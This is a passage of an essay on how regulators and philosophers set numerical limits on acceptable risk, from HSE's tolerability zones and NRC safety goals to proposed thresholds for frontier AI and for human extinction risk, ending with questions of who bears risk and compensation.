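Small changes in method could greatly change the result. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person, but another reasonable method put the value at $100 at most. Under a third-power rule, that tenfold difference would change the acceptable risk by a factor of a thousand.

Otway and Cohen also doubted that past behaviour reveals what risks people find acceptable. Accident records show the actual risk, but people act on what they believe the risk is, and they may be badly informed. Starr had noticed that more people drove as driving became safer. Otway and Cohen pointed out that incomes roughly quadrupled while car use rose sevenfold, so more people may have driven because they could afford cars.

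Even a perfect record of the risks people have tolerated would not show which risks they ought to tolerate. As Fischhoff argued, people accept options rather than risks, and they may have had no better option. Starr's premise that people find the right level of risk by trial and error fits catastrophes especially badly, because a single error might leave nobody to correct it. Humanity has lived with nuclear weapons for about eighty years, but it would be odd to conclude from this that it has found the right level of nuclear risk.

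### Britain's three zones

British regulators also started from existing risks, but they added judgement. In 1986, after a public inquiry into the proposed Sizewell B nuclear power station, Sir Frank Layfield recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish guidelines on tolerable risk. In response, HSE published *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* in 1988 and revised it in 1992. For HSE, accepting a risk means being prepared to take it more or less as it is, while tolerating a risk means living with it for the sake of some benefit and expecting someone to keep it under review and reduce it where possible.

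HSE's scheme has three zones, with these yearly risks of death for an individual:

| Zone | Workers | Members of the public | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | The activity must become safer or stop, barring exceptional reasons |
| Tolerable | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million | Risk must be as low as reasonably practicable |
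| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million | HSE does not usually ask for more |

"As low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, means that a company must keep reducing a risk until the next reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, for example, a company might have to install equipment that costs £5 million per death prevented, but not equipment that costs £200 million. The principle doesn't specify where between those figures the duty ends. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that critics find ALARP vague and blame it for excessive caution and for stifling innovation.

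HSE based the upper limit for workers on the most dangerous ordinary jobs. It found that 1 in 1,000 a year was about the highest risk of death that any large group of British workers normally accepted. Only fishermen and a few small groups, such as divers and helicopter pilots, faced more. HSE thought the limit for the public should be at least ten times stricter, and noted that 1 in 10,000 happened to match the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. One in a million was roughly the risk of being electrocuted at home, which doesn't change how people behave.

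None of this shows that the limit for the public should be ten times stricter rather than five or fifty. HSE's figures also depend on what industry can achieve. Michael Barnes, the inspector at a later inquiry, proposed a limit of 1 in 100,000 for the public. HSE kept 1 in 10,000 for industry in general but adopted his figure as a benchmark for new nuclear stations, partly because they could meet it.

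In practice the upper limits "rarely bite", as HSE put it in 2001. The yearly death rate was about 1 in 13,000 in farming and forestry, 1 in 15,000 in mining and 1 in 21,000 in construction, all far below the limit for workers. HSE set the limits with the activities that are hardest to control in mind, so ALARP is the more demanding rule for most companies. HSE also calls its figures guidelines, not rigid benchmarks. In June 2025 HSE was reviewing its ALARP guidance for inspectors but did not intend to change the principles behind the three zones.

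### Jet crashes, coal and old trains

American nuclear regulators made their comparisons more explicit. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, takes advice from a committee of safety experts. According to the NRC's 2025 history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, the committee suggested in 1976 that the chance of a serious accident should be no more than one in a million per reactor each year. By "serious", the committee meant about as bad as the crash of a mid-sized jet airliner.

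In 1980 the committee compared nuclear power with coal, its main competitor. Pollution from a coal plant would kill an estimated 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours generated, a little over a year's output for a large power station. The committee proposed that a nuclear plant producing the same amount should cause no more than 10 delayed deaths from cancer, the low end of the estimate for coal, with a goal of fewer than two. It also proposed a version of ALARP under which owners would spend up to $1 million to prevent a delayed cancer death and $5 million to prevent an early death.

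As the NRC summarises its final goals, from 1986, an average person living near a plant should be no more than 0.1% as likely to die promptly from a reactor accident as from all other accidents. Their risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1% of their risk of fatal cancer from all other causes. If the chance of dying in an ordinary accident is 1 in 2,000 a year, the goal for reactor accidents is no more than 1 in 2 million a year. The goals were not regulations, but they influenced decisions such as whether to require safety improvements at existing plants.

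The French railways use a simpler rule called GAME, from the French for "overall at least equivalent". A new system must be at least as safe overall as comparable existing ones, so one kind of accident may become more common if others become correspondingly rarer. This is close to the comparative standard, except that the new system only has to match the old one. Because each improvement can become the reference for the next system, the permitted risk tends to fall over time. But the rule can't be applied to a technology with no comparable predecessor.

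A fixed limit is often a comparison that a regulator made once and wrote down, and the choice of comparison can matter more than the decision to have a limit. In the invented example, the risk of catastrophe over the century is 18% without the technology. If a new technology could add no more than 0.1% of the existing risk, as in the American goals, the limit would be about 0.02%, and a technology with a 5% transition risk would exceed that limit by a factor of more than 250. The same technology would pass a rule like the French one, applied to total risk, because it would lower total risk to 10%.

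### One death at a time or a thousand together

Individual risk is the chance that a particular person dies, while societal risk is the chance that a single event kills many people. Suppose a million people each face a one-in-a-million risk of death every year. If the dangers are separate, about one person will die each year. If they all live beside a plant that would kill everyone at once, there will almost certainly be no deaths this year, but there is a one-in-a-million chance that all of them will die. The individual risk is the same in both cases, so a regulator who wants to treat them differently needs a limit on societal risk.

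Regulators often express such limits as a curve that shows, for each number of deaths, N, the permitted frequency of accidents that kill at least that many people. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) set one point on such a curve when it proposed that an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE based its criteria on a study of the chemical and oil installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames, where ministers judged the danger that remained after safety improvements to be just tolerable.

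A Dutch rule for hazardous sites sets a limit that depends on the number of deaths. It permits accidents that kill 10N or more people with a frequency of up to 10⁻⁵/N² a year. The limit is 1 in 100,000 a year for accidents that kill ten or more people (N = 1) and 1 in a billion a year for those that kill 1,000 or more (N = 100).

| Deaths in one accident | Highest permitted frequency | Expected deaths a year at that frequency |
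|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 a year | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 1 in 10 million a year | 0.00001 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion a year | 0.000001 |

The last column falls by a factor of ten at each step because the rule is stricter about deaths that happen together. The rule would allow a plant with a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing ten people but forbid one with a 1 in 10 million chance of killing a thousand, although expected deaths are the same at both. The American committee also gave large accidents extra weight, but less than this rule does. Its coefficient of 1.2, applied as a power, makes 1,000 early deaths in one accident count as about 4,000.

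Large accidents do not obviously deserve extra weight. A regulator who spends money on preventing one rare disaster may save fewer lives than one who spends the same amount on preventing ordinary accidents, and each victim loses as much either way. But a large accident can do harm that a count of deaths leaves out, such as destroying a community or overwhelming the hospitals that would have treated survivors. This argument gets stronger as accidents approach the scale of a civilisation, because there may be nobody left outside to help.

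But extending these curves to catastrophes gives very different answers. Under the Dutch formula, the limit for an event that kills a billion people would be 10⁻²¹ a year, which no developer could ever show it had met. Extending the British point so that expected deaths stay constant gives a limit of 10⁻¹¹ a year, ten billion times higher. HSE would object to this extension, since it warns that its criterion may not suit even burst dams or crushes at sports stadiums.

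### How far the limits differ

Regulators largely agree on a limit for individual risk. Many use one in a million a year, and Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators copied this figure from one another. Econlib's *Risk and Safety* traces it to the US Food and Drug Administration, which wanted a number practically equivalent to zero. The limit is small, since everyone has roughly a one-in-a-million chance of dying every hour.

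Societal limits vary far more. In a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, the acceptable frequency of an accident killing 1,000 people ranges from one in a million a year, under a British rule for transporting dangerous substances, to one in 100 billion a year, under a Swiss rule for fixed installations and tunnels. Under the Swiss rule, anything above one in a billion is unacceptable, yet a risk a thousand times that limit would be acceptable under the British one. The rules cover different activities, which may justify part of the gap but seems unlikely to justify all of it.

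Limits vary partly because they apply to different units, such as a flight-hour or a reactor. Under American aviation guidance, failures that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. If airlines fly 100 million hours a year, a failure at that rate will happen about once a decade. Similarly, a limit of one in a million a year per reactor allows a country with a hundred reactors a total risk of 1 in 10,000 a year. A limit on each AI model would also allow the total risk to grow if companies released many models.

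Dividing a danger into categories has a similar effect. American regulators once set a limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch: explosive debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million, which left the total about the same. If they had kept the separate limits and added a fourth for a newly recognised danger, the permitted total would have risen without anyone deciding that launches should be more dangerous.

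### Limits for advanced AI

Koessler and colleagues argued for similar limits on AI in 2024. They distinguish a risk threshold, which limits the probability and severity of harm, from a capability threshold, which is an ability, such as guiding an amateur through making a biological weapon, that triggers extra safeguards. Most AI companies that have thresholds use capability thresholds.

Koessler and colleagues give five arguments for risk thresholds. The thresholds address harm itself, whereas a capability might turn out to be harmless. They let regulators treat different dangers consistently, by applying the same limit to deaths from cyberattacks and from engineered diseases. They give companies a reason to act on their risk estimates. Setting a threshold in advance also prevents a company from deciding, after seeing its results, that whatever risk it found is acceptable. And because a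 threshold doesn't prescribe particular safeguards, developers can look for better or cheaper ones.

The main argument against a fixed limit is that the risks are hard to estimate, especially because companies understand their models but governments hold the intelligence about possible attackers. Another objection is that AI, like electricity, has too many uses for a developer to foresee or answer for them all. Koessler and colleagues reply that regulators can specify which harms count, perhaps starting with single events that cause large-scale damage.

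They also concede that a threshold rewards companies for producing low risk estimates. One remedy is to ask different outside assessors about different stages of an attack, so that no single assessor controls the final figure. The last objection is that any threshold involves hard moral choices, such as how much weight to give future generations. But companies already make those choices whenever they release a model, without stating them.

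Koessler and colleagues conclude that risk thresholds should "inform" decisions but not determine them. Suppose a government decided that AI should add no more than 1 in 10,000 a year to the chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people. Researchers would estimate how much help a model would have to give attackers to add that much risk, and that level of help would become the capability threshold. Developers would then test whether their models reach the threshold, which is easier than estimating the risk each time. If a risk estimate exceeded the limit, the result might be more testing or a report to the board or regulator, instead of an automatic ban.

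This is a reasonable response to poor estimates, but it makes a limit less useful, because a company that may go ahead despite exceeding a threshold can again decide afterwards that the risk is acceptable. The problem is smaller if a regulator makes that decision, and Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate bodies to define the thresholds.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds, which they could define by capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the way people use a model. A company could therefore keep the promise without stating any probability.

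Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, found that nobody had published an authoritative set of thresholds and that most companies still defined their cyberattack thresholds by model capability. They argue that thresholds should be quantitative, so that people can tell when a model is approaching one. They propose using a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability attached to each link, which analysts update as evidence arrives. They try it on phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. Analysts can measure how convincing AI-written messages are, how well they target individuals and how many of them criminals can send. Phishing is a favourable case because it happens constantly. A network for a catastrophe that has never happened would need many more guesses.

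Established risk management requires an organisation to choose its criteria for acceptable risk during planning, before it measures anything. But Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, find that the safety practices emerging at AI companies often depart from established methods and may undermine them. Most existing standards for managing AI risk predate general-purpose models, and there is no stable scientific consensus to replace them.

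Nuclear regulation went through a similar period. The British engineer F. R. Farmer proposed a numerical limit for reactor accidents in 1967. No method existed for estimating the overall risk from an American reactor until 1975, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission did not settle its safety goals until 1986.

### Is a fixed limit arbitrary?

The main objection to a fixed limit is that it ignores benefits. If the limit is a 1% chance of catastrophe, a government must reject a technology that would end most disease if its risk is 1.1%, but may approve one that would make televisions slightly better if its risk is 0.9%.

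The approval is easier to deal with than the rejection. A limit sets only the maximum risk a technology may carry, so a regulator can add other requirements. In Britain, a risk just under the limit must still bring some benefit and be as low as reasonably practicable. A company that could avoid a 0.9% risk by not making slightly better televisions would fail both conditions.

Regulators consider benefits when they set the limit. HSE tolerates more risk to workers, who receive wages, than to people who live near the site. It also applies stricter limits to new housing beside a chemical plant than to a plant that is already there, partly because refusing permission for the houses costs relatively little. Maritime regulators went further. They used company revenues to calculate how much benefit airlines produce for each death, then applied the same ratio to ships. Because the limit already takes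 benefits into account, a regulator can refuse to weigh them again for every applicant who claims to be a special case.

Whether that refusal makes sense depends on how well the regulator would judge the special cases. Suppose a hundred proposals exceed the limit and ten of them deserve approval anyway. A strict limit loses the benefits of those ten. A regulator who considered each proposal separately might recognise all ten but also be persuaded to approve some of the other ninety. If a bad approval does as much harm as a good one does good, judging case by case is better as long as the regulator makes fewer than ten such mistakes. If it does a hundred times as much harm, a single mistake makes the strict limit better. So a limit is most useful when mistakes are disastrous and applicants are persuasive, and both may well be true of transformative technologies.

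However, this defence works best for a group of similar activities. All nuclear power stations make electricity, so a regulator can judge the value of electricity once and apply the result to each station. Nobody can do that for the first technology of its kind. A limit set before anyone understands its benefits may be badly wrong, and one set afterwards is no different from weighing that technology's own risks and benefits. The maritime method wouldn't help much with AI because, as Koessler and colleagues point out, company revenues may not reflect benefits such as fundamental scientific advances.

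A fixed limit can also shift applicants' special pleading from claims of exceptional benefits to claims of low risk. Such claims are hard to make in construction, where the regulator has years of death records, but much easier with AI, where estimates vary so widely that a developer could meet almost any limit by choosing an expert whose estimate is low enough. A fixed limit therefore needs independent estimates at least as much as the balancing standard does.

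A fixed limit is hardest to apply when refusing the technology is dangerous too. Most regulators can assume that turning down a chemical plant leaves the people nearby reasonably safe. In the invented example, if a catastrophe would kill a billion of the world's eight billion people, each person already has about a 1 in 4,000 chance each year of dying in one. Launching the technology would raise that to about 1 in 160 for one year and then lower it to 1 in 16,000. HSE's limit for the public is 1 in 10,000 a year. That limit applies to a single plant, but if a government applied it to catastrophic risk as a whole, both launching and refusing would break it, and the government would still have to compare the two.

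## Is there a chance of extinction that no benefit justifies?

Regulators' limits on societal risk are meant for accidents that kill tens, hundreds or thousands of people. A few scientists and philosophers have suggested how much risk of human extinction would be acceptable, with figures from 2% down to 10⁻²² a year. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), the physicist Adrian Kent complained that nobody seemed to have seriously examined how improbable a catastrophe must be before an experiment may go ahead.

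### Three in a million

The oldest figure comes from Arthur Compton, a physicist who helped lead the American project to build the atomic bomb. According to Nautilus, Compton later recalled Robert Oppenheimer explaining that the bomb's heat might start a fusion reaction in the hydrogen of the oceans or the nitrogen of the air. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview in which Compton said it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity.

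Compton apparently did accept some risk, but accounts of the interview disagree about how much. In Kent's version, Compton would have stopped the bomb tests if the chance of a global catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and the calculated figure was slightly less. Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, puts the calculated figure at slightly less than one in three million, about a ninth of Kent's. With a world population of around 2.3 billion, the higher figure would mean about 7,000 expected deaths and the lower one about 800.

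No known calculation supports either number. The Los Alamos report argued from established physics that nobody should expect a runaway reaction. It allowed a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way and recommended further work, but did not estimate the risk. In 2000 Kent asked Hans Bethe, a leading physicist on the project, about the puzzle. Bethe replied through a colleague that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Kent still thinks Compton probably gave the figure, because Compton never corrected the interview. If so, it shows what risk Compton considered acceptable fourteen years after the first test, but not that anyone applied a limit at the time of the test.

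PC Gamer reported that the physicist Max Tegmark wants AI companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that people will lose control of a superintelligence. This would estimate the risk, but someone would still have to decide what probability is too high.

### The collider that might have eaten the Earth

Around 1999, before Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York started up a new particle collider, physicists considered whether it could destroy the planet. The worry was a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical speck of exotic matter that would convert everything it touched into more of itself. Physicists had strong theoretical reasons to think this impossible. Two groups also looked for evidence in nature, where cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or many stars.

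One group calculated that the chance of a quick catastrophe over the collider's ten-year life was below 1 in 50 million and called this bound "safe and stringent". The other group made several calculations and at first said that even a bound of 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error".

Kent multiplied these bounds by the six billion people then alive. A risk of 1 in 50 million comes to 120 expected deaths, and he doubted that any government would approve a collider certain to kill 120 people. The leader of a safety panel at CERN, the European physics laboratory, called this multiplication "absurd", but the second group withdrew its reassuring descriptions after Kent criticised them. The bounds were only upper limits, and Kent accepted that the true risk might well be zero. He argued that an upper limit is reassuring by itself only if people would accept a risk that high.

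Kent derived his own limit from British guidelines on nuclear waste. Under these, operators were supposed to keep reducing the yearly risk to the people most exposed until it was below one in a million, and the accidents would typically kill about five people. Extinction would kill six billion, roughly a billion times as many, so he concluded that its risk should be at least a billion times lower, or below 10⁻¹⁵ a year. He then considered future generations. If ten billion people were alive at any time for the next billion years, and each lived for a century, extinction would mean the loss of 10¹⁷ lives. That is ten million times the present population, so the limit falls to 10⁻²² a year.

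Kent's argument is weak at its first step. The guidelines allow each exposed person a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death, which is the risk each person would face from a one-in-a-million yearly chance of extinction. His much lower figure of 10⁻¹⁵ follows only if the guidelines limit expected deaths rather than individual risk. He also conceded that weighing the benefits of research might show this figure to be too strict.

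In *Obligations to future generations and acceptable risks of human extinction*, Tonn (2009) derived limits on extinction risk from three duties: to treat future generations fairly, to let humanity complete its unfinished business, and to keep its options open. The limits were all 10⁻²⁰ or lower. Kent estimates the risk of extinction from a large asteroid at between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ a year, at least a hundred billion times higher. Natural risk already exceeds such a limit, so the limit could apply only to the risks that people add.

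### Reactors and Faust

In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), the computer scientist Stuart Russell reasons that if people accept a one-in-ten-million chance of a nuclear reactor meltdown each year, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He concludes that today's AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. Those multiples correspond to a risk of about 0.1% a year, or roughly 10% over a century. If the entire 10% risk fell in one year, the systems would be at least ten million times too dangerous.

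The comparison is persuasive because, as Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) observed, almost nobody would tolerate a one-in-ten risk of catastrophe from a plane, a drug or a reactor. But the reactor comparison also gives a reason to be stricter than Russell, whose limit for extinction is only ten to a hundred times stricter than the one for a meltdown. If a meltdown killed 8,000 people, extinction would kill a million times as many, so keeping expected deaths the same would require a limit a million times stricter, or one in ten trillion.

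The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gives the most permissive figure in *Should GPT exist?* (2023). He defines a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest chance of existential catastrophe they would accept for everyone to learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He confesses that his own "might be as high as 0.02". This figure applies to one particular benefit, so it isn't an upper limit for all benefits. Someone with the same curiosity might accept more risk if the benefit also included a cure for ageing.

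Some readers took the 2% as Aaronson's estimate of the danger from AI. In a follow-up, *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he distinguished that estimate from his Faust parameter. He then gave a chance of around 2% that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction, and a similar or higher chance that it would play one in saving humanity. He favoured going ahead "with extreme caution". This second argument compares two risks and would work without a Faust parameter.

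| Proposal | Highest acceptable chance of extinction | Expected deaths among eight billion people |
|---|---|---|
| Aaronson, for the answers to the greatest questions | 2%, once | 160 million |
| Compton, in Kent's version | 3 in a million, once | 24,000 |
| Russell | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion a year | 8 to 80 a year |
| Kent, counting people alive now | 10⁻¹⁵ a year | 1 every 125,000 years |
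| Tonn | 10⁻²⁰ or lower | Less than one in ten billion |
| Kent, counting future lives | 10⁻²² a year | Less than one in a trillion a year |

Stretching the Dutch rule for hazardous sites to eight billion deaths gives an even lower limit, about 10⁻²³ a year. This figure proves little, because it depends almost entirely on how much extra weight the rule gives to large accidents. Keeping expected deaths constant gives a limit of about 10⁻¹⁴, and the American committee's milder weighting gives about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶. All three versions set the same limit for an accident that kills ten people, but at eight billion deaths the highest limit is 800 million times the lowest. Experience with chemical plants can't show which weighting is right for extinction.

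### What is different about extinction?

A company that poisons a river can compensate the people downstream, and the government can tighten the rules. After extinction, there would be nobody to compensate or to learn from the mistake. The forum post *On extinction risk over time and AI* adds that economic growth and cures for disease are meaningless if achieving them kills everyone.

Like extinction, a single death is irreversible. A driver who dies in a crash can't be compensated or enjoy the rest of the journey, yet people reasonably take small risks of dying to visit their friends. The irreversibility of extinction is a reason to count it as an enormous loss, but it takes a further argument to show that no benefit could outweigh a tiny chance of it.

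The further argument usually concerns future generations. Kent asks whether everyone dying would be far worse than almost everyone dying on a planet that stayed habitable. The number of deaths is nearly the same, so anyone who answers yes must care a great deal about the people who would have come later. Kent cares about them, but admits it is hard to say who bears the loss if they never exist.

Future people also can't consent to the risks we take. The philosopher Kristian Skagen Ekeli argues that we know too little about future technology to predict most of what later generations will want, but that we know they will have the same bodily needs as we do. He therefore holds us responsible for avoidable damage to the resources that meet those needs. His argument applies better to a ruined climate than to extinction, which would leave no one in need. Future people can't consent to our turning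 down a protective technology either, though they would inherit the dangers it would have removed.

### Sixty-nine gambles

A society that accepts a 1% chance of extinction 69 times has about a 50% chance of surviving (0.99⁶⁹). If it accepts that risk 459 times, its chance of surviving is about 1%.

*On extinction risk over time and AI* argues for a limit on weighing extinction risk against benefits. If each gamble looks reasonable when it comes up, people will keep accepting them until one goes wrong, so at some point they must refuse all further risk. People who put off refusing will find the same excuse next time, so the post concludes that they must refuse now.

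The conclusion is too strong. Ruin is nearly certain only if the gambles continue and their risks don't shrink quickly. If the first gamble carried a 1% risk and each later one half as much as the last, the chance of surviving all of them would be about 98%. A society could also cap its total risk, at 1% for all time for example, and stop gambling when it reached the cap. The argument does show that limiting the risk of each gamble isn't enough, because a society can stay within the limit every time and still destroy itself. A cap on total risk would solve that problem, but it would need an authority that kept track of everyone's gambles for centuries and that people still obeyed once the cap was reached.

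Risk also accumulates if a civilisation does nothing. At a background risk of 0.2% a year, the civilisation in the invented example has an even chance of catastrophe within about 350 years. If it takes the 5% gamble and lowers the background risk to 0.05% a year, that period grows to nearly 1,300 years. So someone worried about accumulating risk should prefer the technology.

The post makes two exceptions. AI would be worth building if it convincingly lowered the overall risk of extinction, for instance by helping with climate change and nuclear disarmament, or if it prevented a fate worse than extinction, such as a permanent and brutal dictatorship. A commenter points out that AI companies expect success to make the world safe from then on. But the commenter also argues that the chance of literal extinction from anything except AI is vanishingly small for now, and that there is time to coordinate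 a long pause. If so, AI has very little extinction risk to remove, and the first exception doesn't apply yet.

### Precaution with conditions

Precautionary principles are an older way of refusing to take a risk. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, governments should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. The declaration doesn't specify how likely the damage must be or which measures to take. A stronger version would forbid anything that might cause a catastrophe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that this would be paralysing, because refusing a technology might cause a catastrophe too.

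Stephen Gardiner, who criticised the "arm the future" argument for geoengineering, proposed a more exact version in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). He took it from the philosopher John Rawls, who had discussed when it is reasonable to follow "maximin", the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is the least bad. As a general rule maximin is absurd, since it would stop people from crossing the road to collect a prize. Gardiner's version applies only under these conditions:

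- The people deciding have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- They care relatively little about what they could gain beyond the worst that the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options have outcomes that they could not accept.
- The outcomes they consider are realistic, and not merely conceivable.

A killer strangelet is probably not a realistic enough threat to meet the principle's conditions, so the principle would not have stopped the collider. An unpredictable new weapon that would make a safe country slightly more powerful might meet them all, in which case the country should do without it. Gardiner thought climate change plausibly met them too, which would support deep cuts in emissions.

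For a transformative technology, two of the conditions for using maximin may not hold. If the technology might cure most diseases, people care very much about the gain. And if background risk could also end in extinction, refusing the technology doesn't guarantee an acceptable outcome. The worst outcome is then the same whether the society launches or refuses, so maximin favors neither choice.

Gardiner's principle also differs from a numerical limit. It applies only when nobody can trust the probabilities, whereas a government needs good estimates to tell whether a risk is above or below a limit such as one in a million.

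### A limit that keeps people in danger

Suppose that a government forbids any technology with more than a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction, and that every catastrophe in the invented example is an extinction. Engineers have reduced the technology's one-off risk from 5% to one in a thousand, and it still cuts background risk from 0.2% to 0.05% a year.

The technology adds 0.1 percentage points of extinction risk, a thousand times the limit, so the government must refuse it. But the technology also removes 0.15 points of risk every year, which offsets the added risk in about eight months. Over a century, the total risk of extinction would be 5% with the technology and 18% without it. In a population of eight billion, applying the limit therefore results in about a billion more expected deaths.

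Waiting for the technology to meet the limit doesn't help much. If safety work cut the one-off risk by 10% a year, getting from one in a thousand to one in a million would take more than 65 years. Background risk would accumulate in the meantime, and the total risk over the century would be about 14%.

Aaronson thinks that something similar has already happened. Activists who fought nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s were sure that they were protecting humanity. He argues that they made reactors slow and expensive to build, which increased the use of fossil fuels and contributed to climate change. However much they contributed, they considered the danger of reactors but not the danger of what would be used instead.

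Kent rejects a related argument, the "asteroid test", which holds that an artificial risk of extinction is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids. He asks why one danger should justify adding another that people could easily avoid. An industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year could hardly defend itself by pointing out that everyone dies eventually. This is a good argument for limiting the risk from colliders, which don't reduce the risk from asteroids, but it doesn't help when removing a larger danger requires accepting a new one.

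### If the world is already over the limit

A defender of the limit could apply it to total risk instead of to each technology. Launching and refusing would then both break it, as with HSE's limit for the public. Total risk in the year of the launch would be about 0.15% if the government went ahead and 0.2% if it refused. The obvious choice would be the option that lowers total risk the most, but that applies the comparative standard again.

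The real world is probably in the same position. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that in March 2026 users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave, on average, a 5% chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with about three percentage points of that due to AI. The other two points come to nearly 0.03% a year, more than 200 times a limit of one in a million. Governments could still use a limit on total risk as a target. Tonn and Stiefel (2014), in *Human extinction risk and uncertainty*, found little research on what society should do if the estimated risk is already above an acceptable level.

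Suspending the limit whenever the baseline exceeds it would let the government approve the protective technology. But if the Metaculus forecasts are roughly right, the limit would be suspended today and for the foreseeable future. Suspension would also exempt every other technology, including ones that protect nobody. And a government that let the danger of war grow would loosen the rules for its own laboratories.

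A narrower exception avoids this. A technology could exceed the limit only if it lowered the total risk of extinction and no safer option would do the same. The limit would still stop a reckless physics experiment. The drawback is that developers would all try to qualify for the exception, and someone would have to judge their claims using the estimates that the limit was supposed to make less important.

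The narrower rule would also forbid some enormous benefits, such as a cure for cancer with a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing extinction. Cancer kills around ten million people a year, while the cure would cause a one-time expected loss of 80,000 people alive now. Refusing the cure looks terribly wrong if only those people count. But if extinction would also prevent Kent's 10¹⁷ future lives, the expected loss is a trillion lives, and refusing the cure until researchers have made it safer looks right. A strict limit on extinction risk is therefore much easier to defend if we give future people nearly full weight.

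The remaining defence is to treat the limit as a constraint on what people may do, whatever happens if they comply. Nobody may gamble with everyone's life at odds worse than one in a million, even to prevent a greater danger, just as a surgeon may not kill one patient to save five. Defending the limit this way means accepting the extra 13 percentage points of extinction risk in the example. That is hard to justify for the potential victims' sake, since the technology would protect most of them too. Many philosophers who believe in constraints allow exceptions when enough lives are at stake, and this case would be an exception if a billion expected deaths are enough.

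The constraint is more plausible for private companies than for governments. A company has no authority to gamble with everyone's life, even at favourable odds, whereas a public body might be able to permit such a gamble. Russell told NDTV that governments should set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence. Fortune (2026) reported that he believes the heads of the main AI companies would like to stop racing but can't do so "unilaterally", because competitors would overtake them and investors would remove them.

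### Where exactly is the line?

Risk is continuous, so any exact limit will separate cases that are almost identical. If the limit were one in a million, an increase in the risk from the cure for cancer from 0.99 to 1.01 in a million would outweigh all the lives the cure would save, although the same increase from 0.50 to 0.52 would hardly matter.

One way to remove the jump is to demand more benefit as the risk, p, approaches the limit, L. If the required benefit is proportional to p/(L − p), a technology at 90% of the limit needs nine times as much benefit as one at half the limit, and a technology at 99% needs 99 times as much. But the required benefit still becomes infinite at L, and the defender still has to explain why it does so there. Nobody can measure the risk of extinction precisely enough to apply such a formula, either.

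A more modest defence is that the line works like a speed limit. Driving at 31 miles an hour isn't much worse than driving at 30, but a town needs a number that drivers know and the police can enforce. This is a sensible reason to have a limit on extinction risk. But defending the limit this way means giving up the claim that no benefit could justify exceeding it, since even speed limits have exceptions for ambulances.

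Weighing benefits against risk can also produce a limit if the benefits are bounded. If no technology could make the future more than k times as valuable as it would otherwise be, the highest acceptable risk is 1 − 1/k. In Charles Jones's model with γ set to 2, even infinite wealth justified only a 7% risk. The limit would fall to one in a million only if the technology could improve the future by no more than a millionth.

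That is reasonable for a transformative technology if people could have the same technology safely a year later, because they would be taking the risk only to have it a year sooner. Bostrom calculates in *Astronomical Waste* that a year's delay loses about a billionth of the future's value, so someone who counted future people equally would accept a risk of about one in a billion, the strict end of Russell's range. In the invented example, the year of delay would also add 0.15 percentage points of background risk, which would raise the acceptable risk to about 0.15%. The technology with the one-in-a-thousand risk would then be acceptable.

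## Does it matter who bears the risk, who gains and who agreed?

A technology can make people safer on average while putting some of them in more danger. Suppose a town of 1,000 people is considering a new safety system. It would cut the risk of dying in an accident from 2% to 1% for 900 residents, but raise it from 1% to 3% for the other 100, who live beside the equipment. Expected deaths would fall from 19 to 12.

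The system passes the comparative standard because it saves seven lives on average. But each of the 100 would face three times as much danger as before, without benefiting from the seven lives saved. Someone who cares only about the total would say that they have no special complaint, because a death is equally bad whoever dies. Under most theories of fair risk, the town owes them something, such as payment or a safer design, but the theories differ on what it owes and whether it may go ahead without providing it.

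### Could the winners compensate the losers?

In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a test for changes that help some people and hurt others. A change passes if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off. Suppose everyone in the town values one percentage point of risk at $100,000, the American figure that Jones used. The 900 winners gain $90 million between them, and the 100 losers lose $20 million. The winners could pay each loser $200,000 and still be $70 million ahead, so the system passes.

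The test doesn't require the neighbours to pay the 100. If they do, and the 100 accept the money, it is hard to see who could still object. If they don't, the 100 bear the extra danger, and it does little for them that their neighbours could have afforded to compensate them.

The test also measures gains and losses in money rather than lives. If the 900 were poor and would pay only $10,000 for each percentage point, their gain would be $9 million, less than the $20 million loss to 100 rich neighbours. The system would fail the test, although it would still save seven lives.

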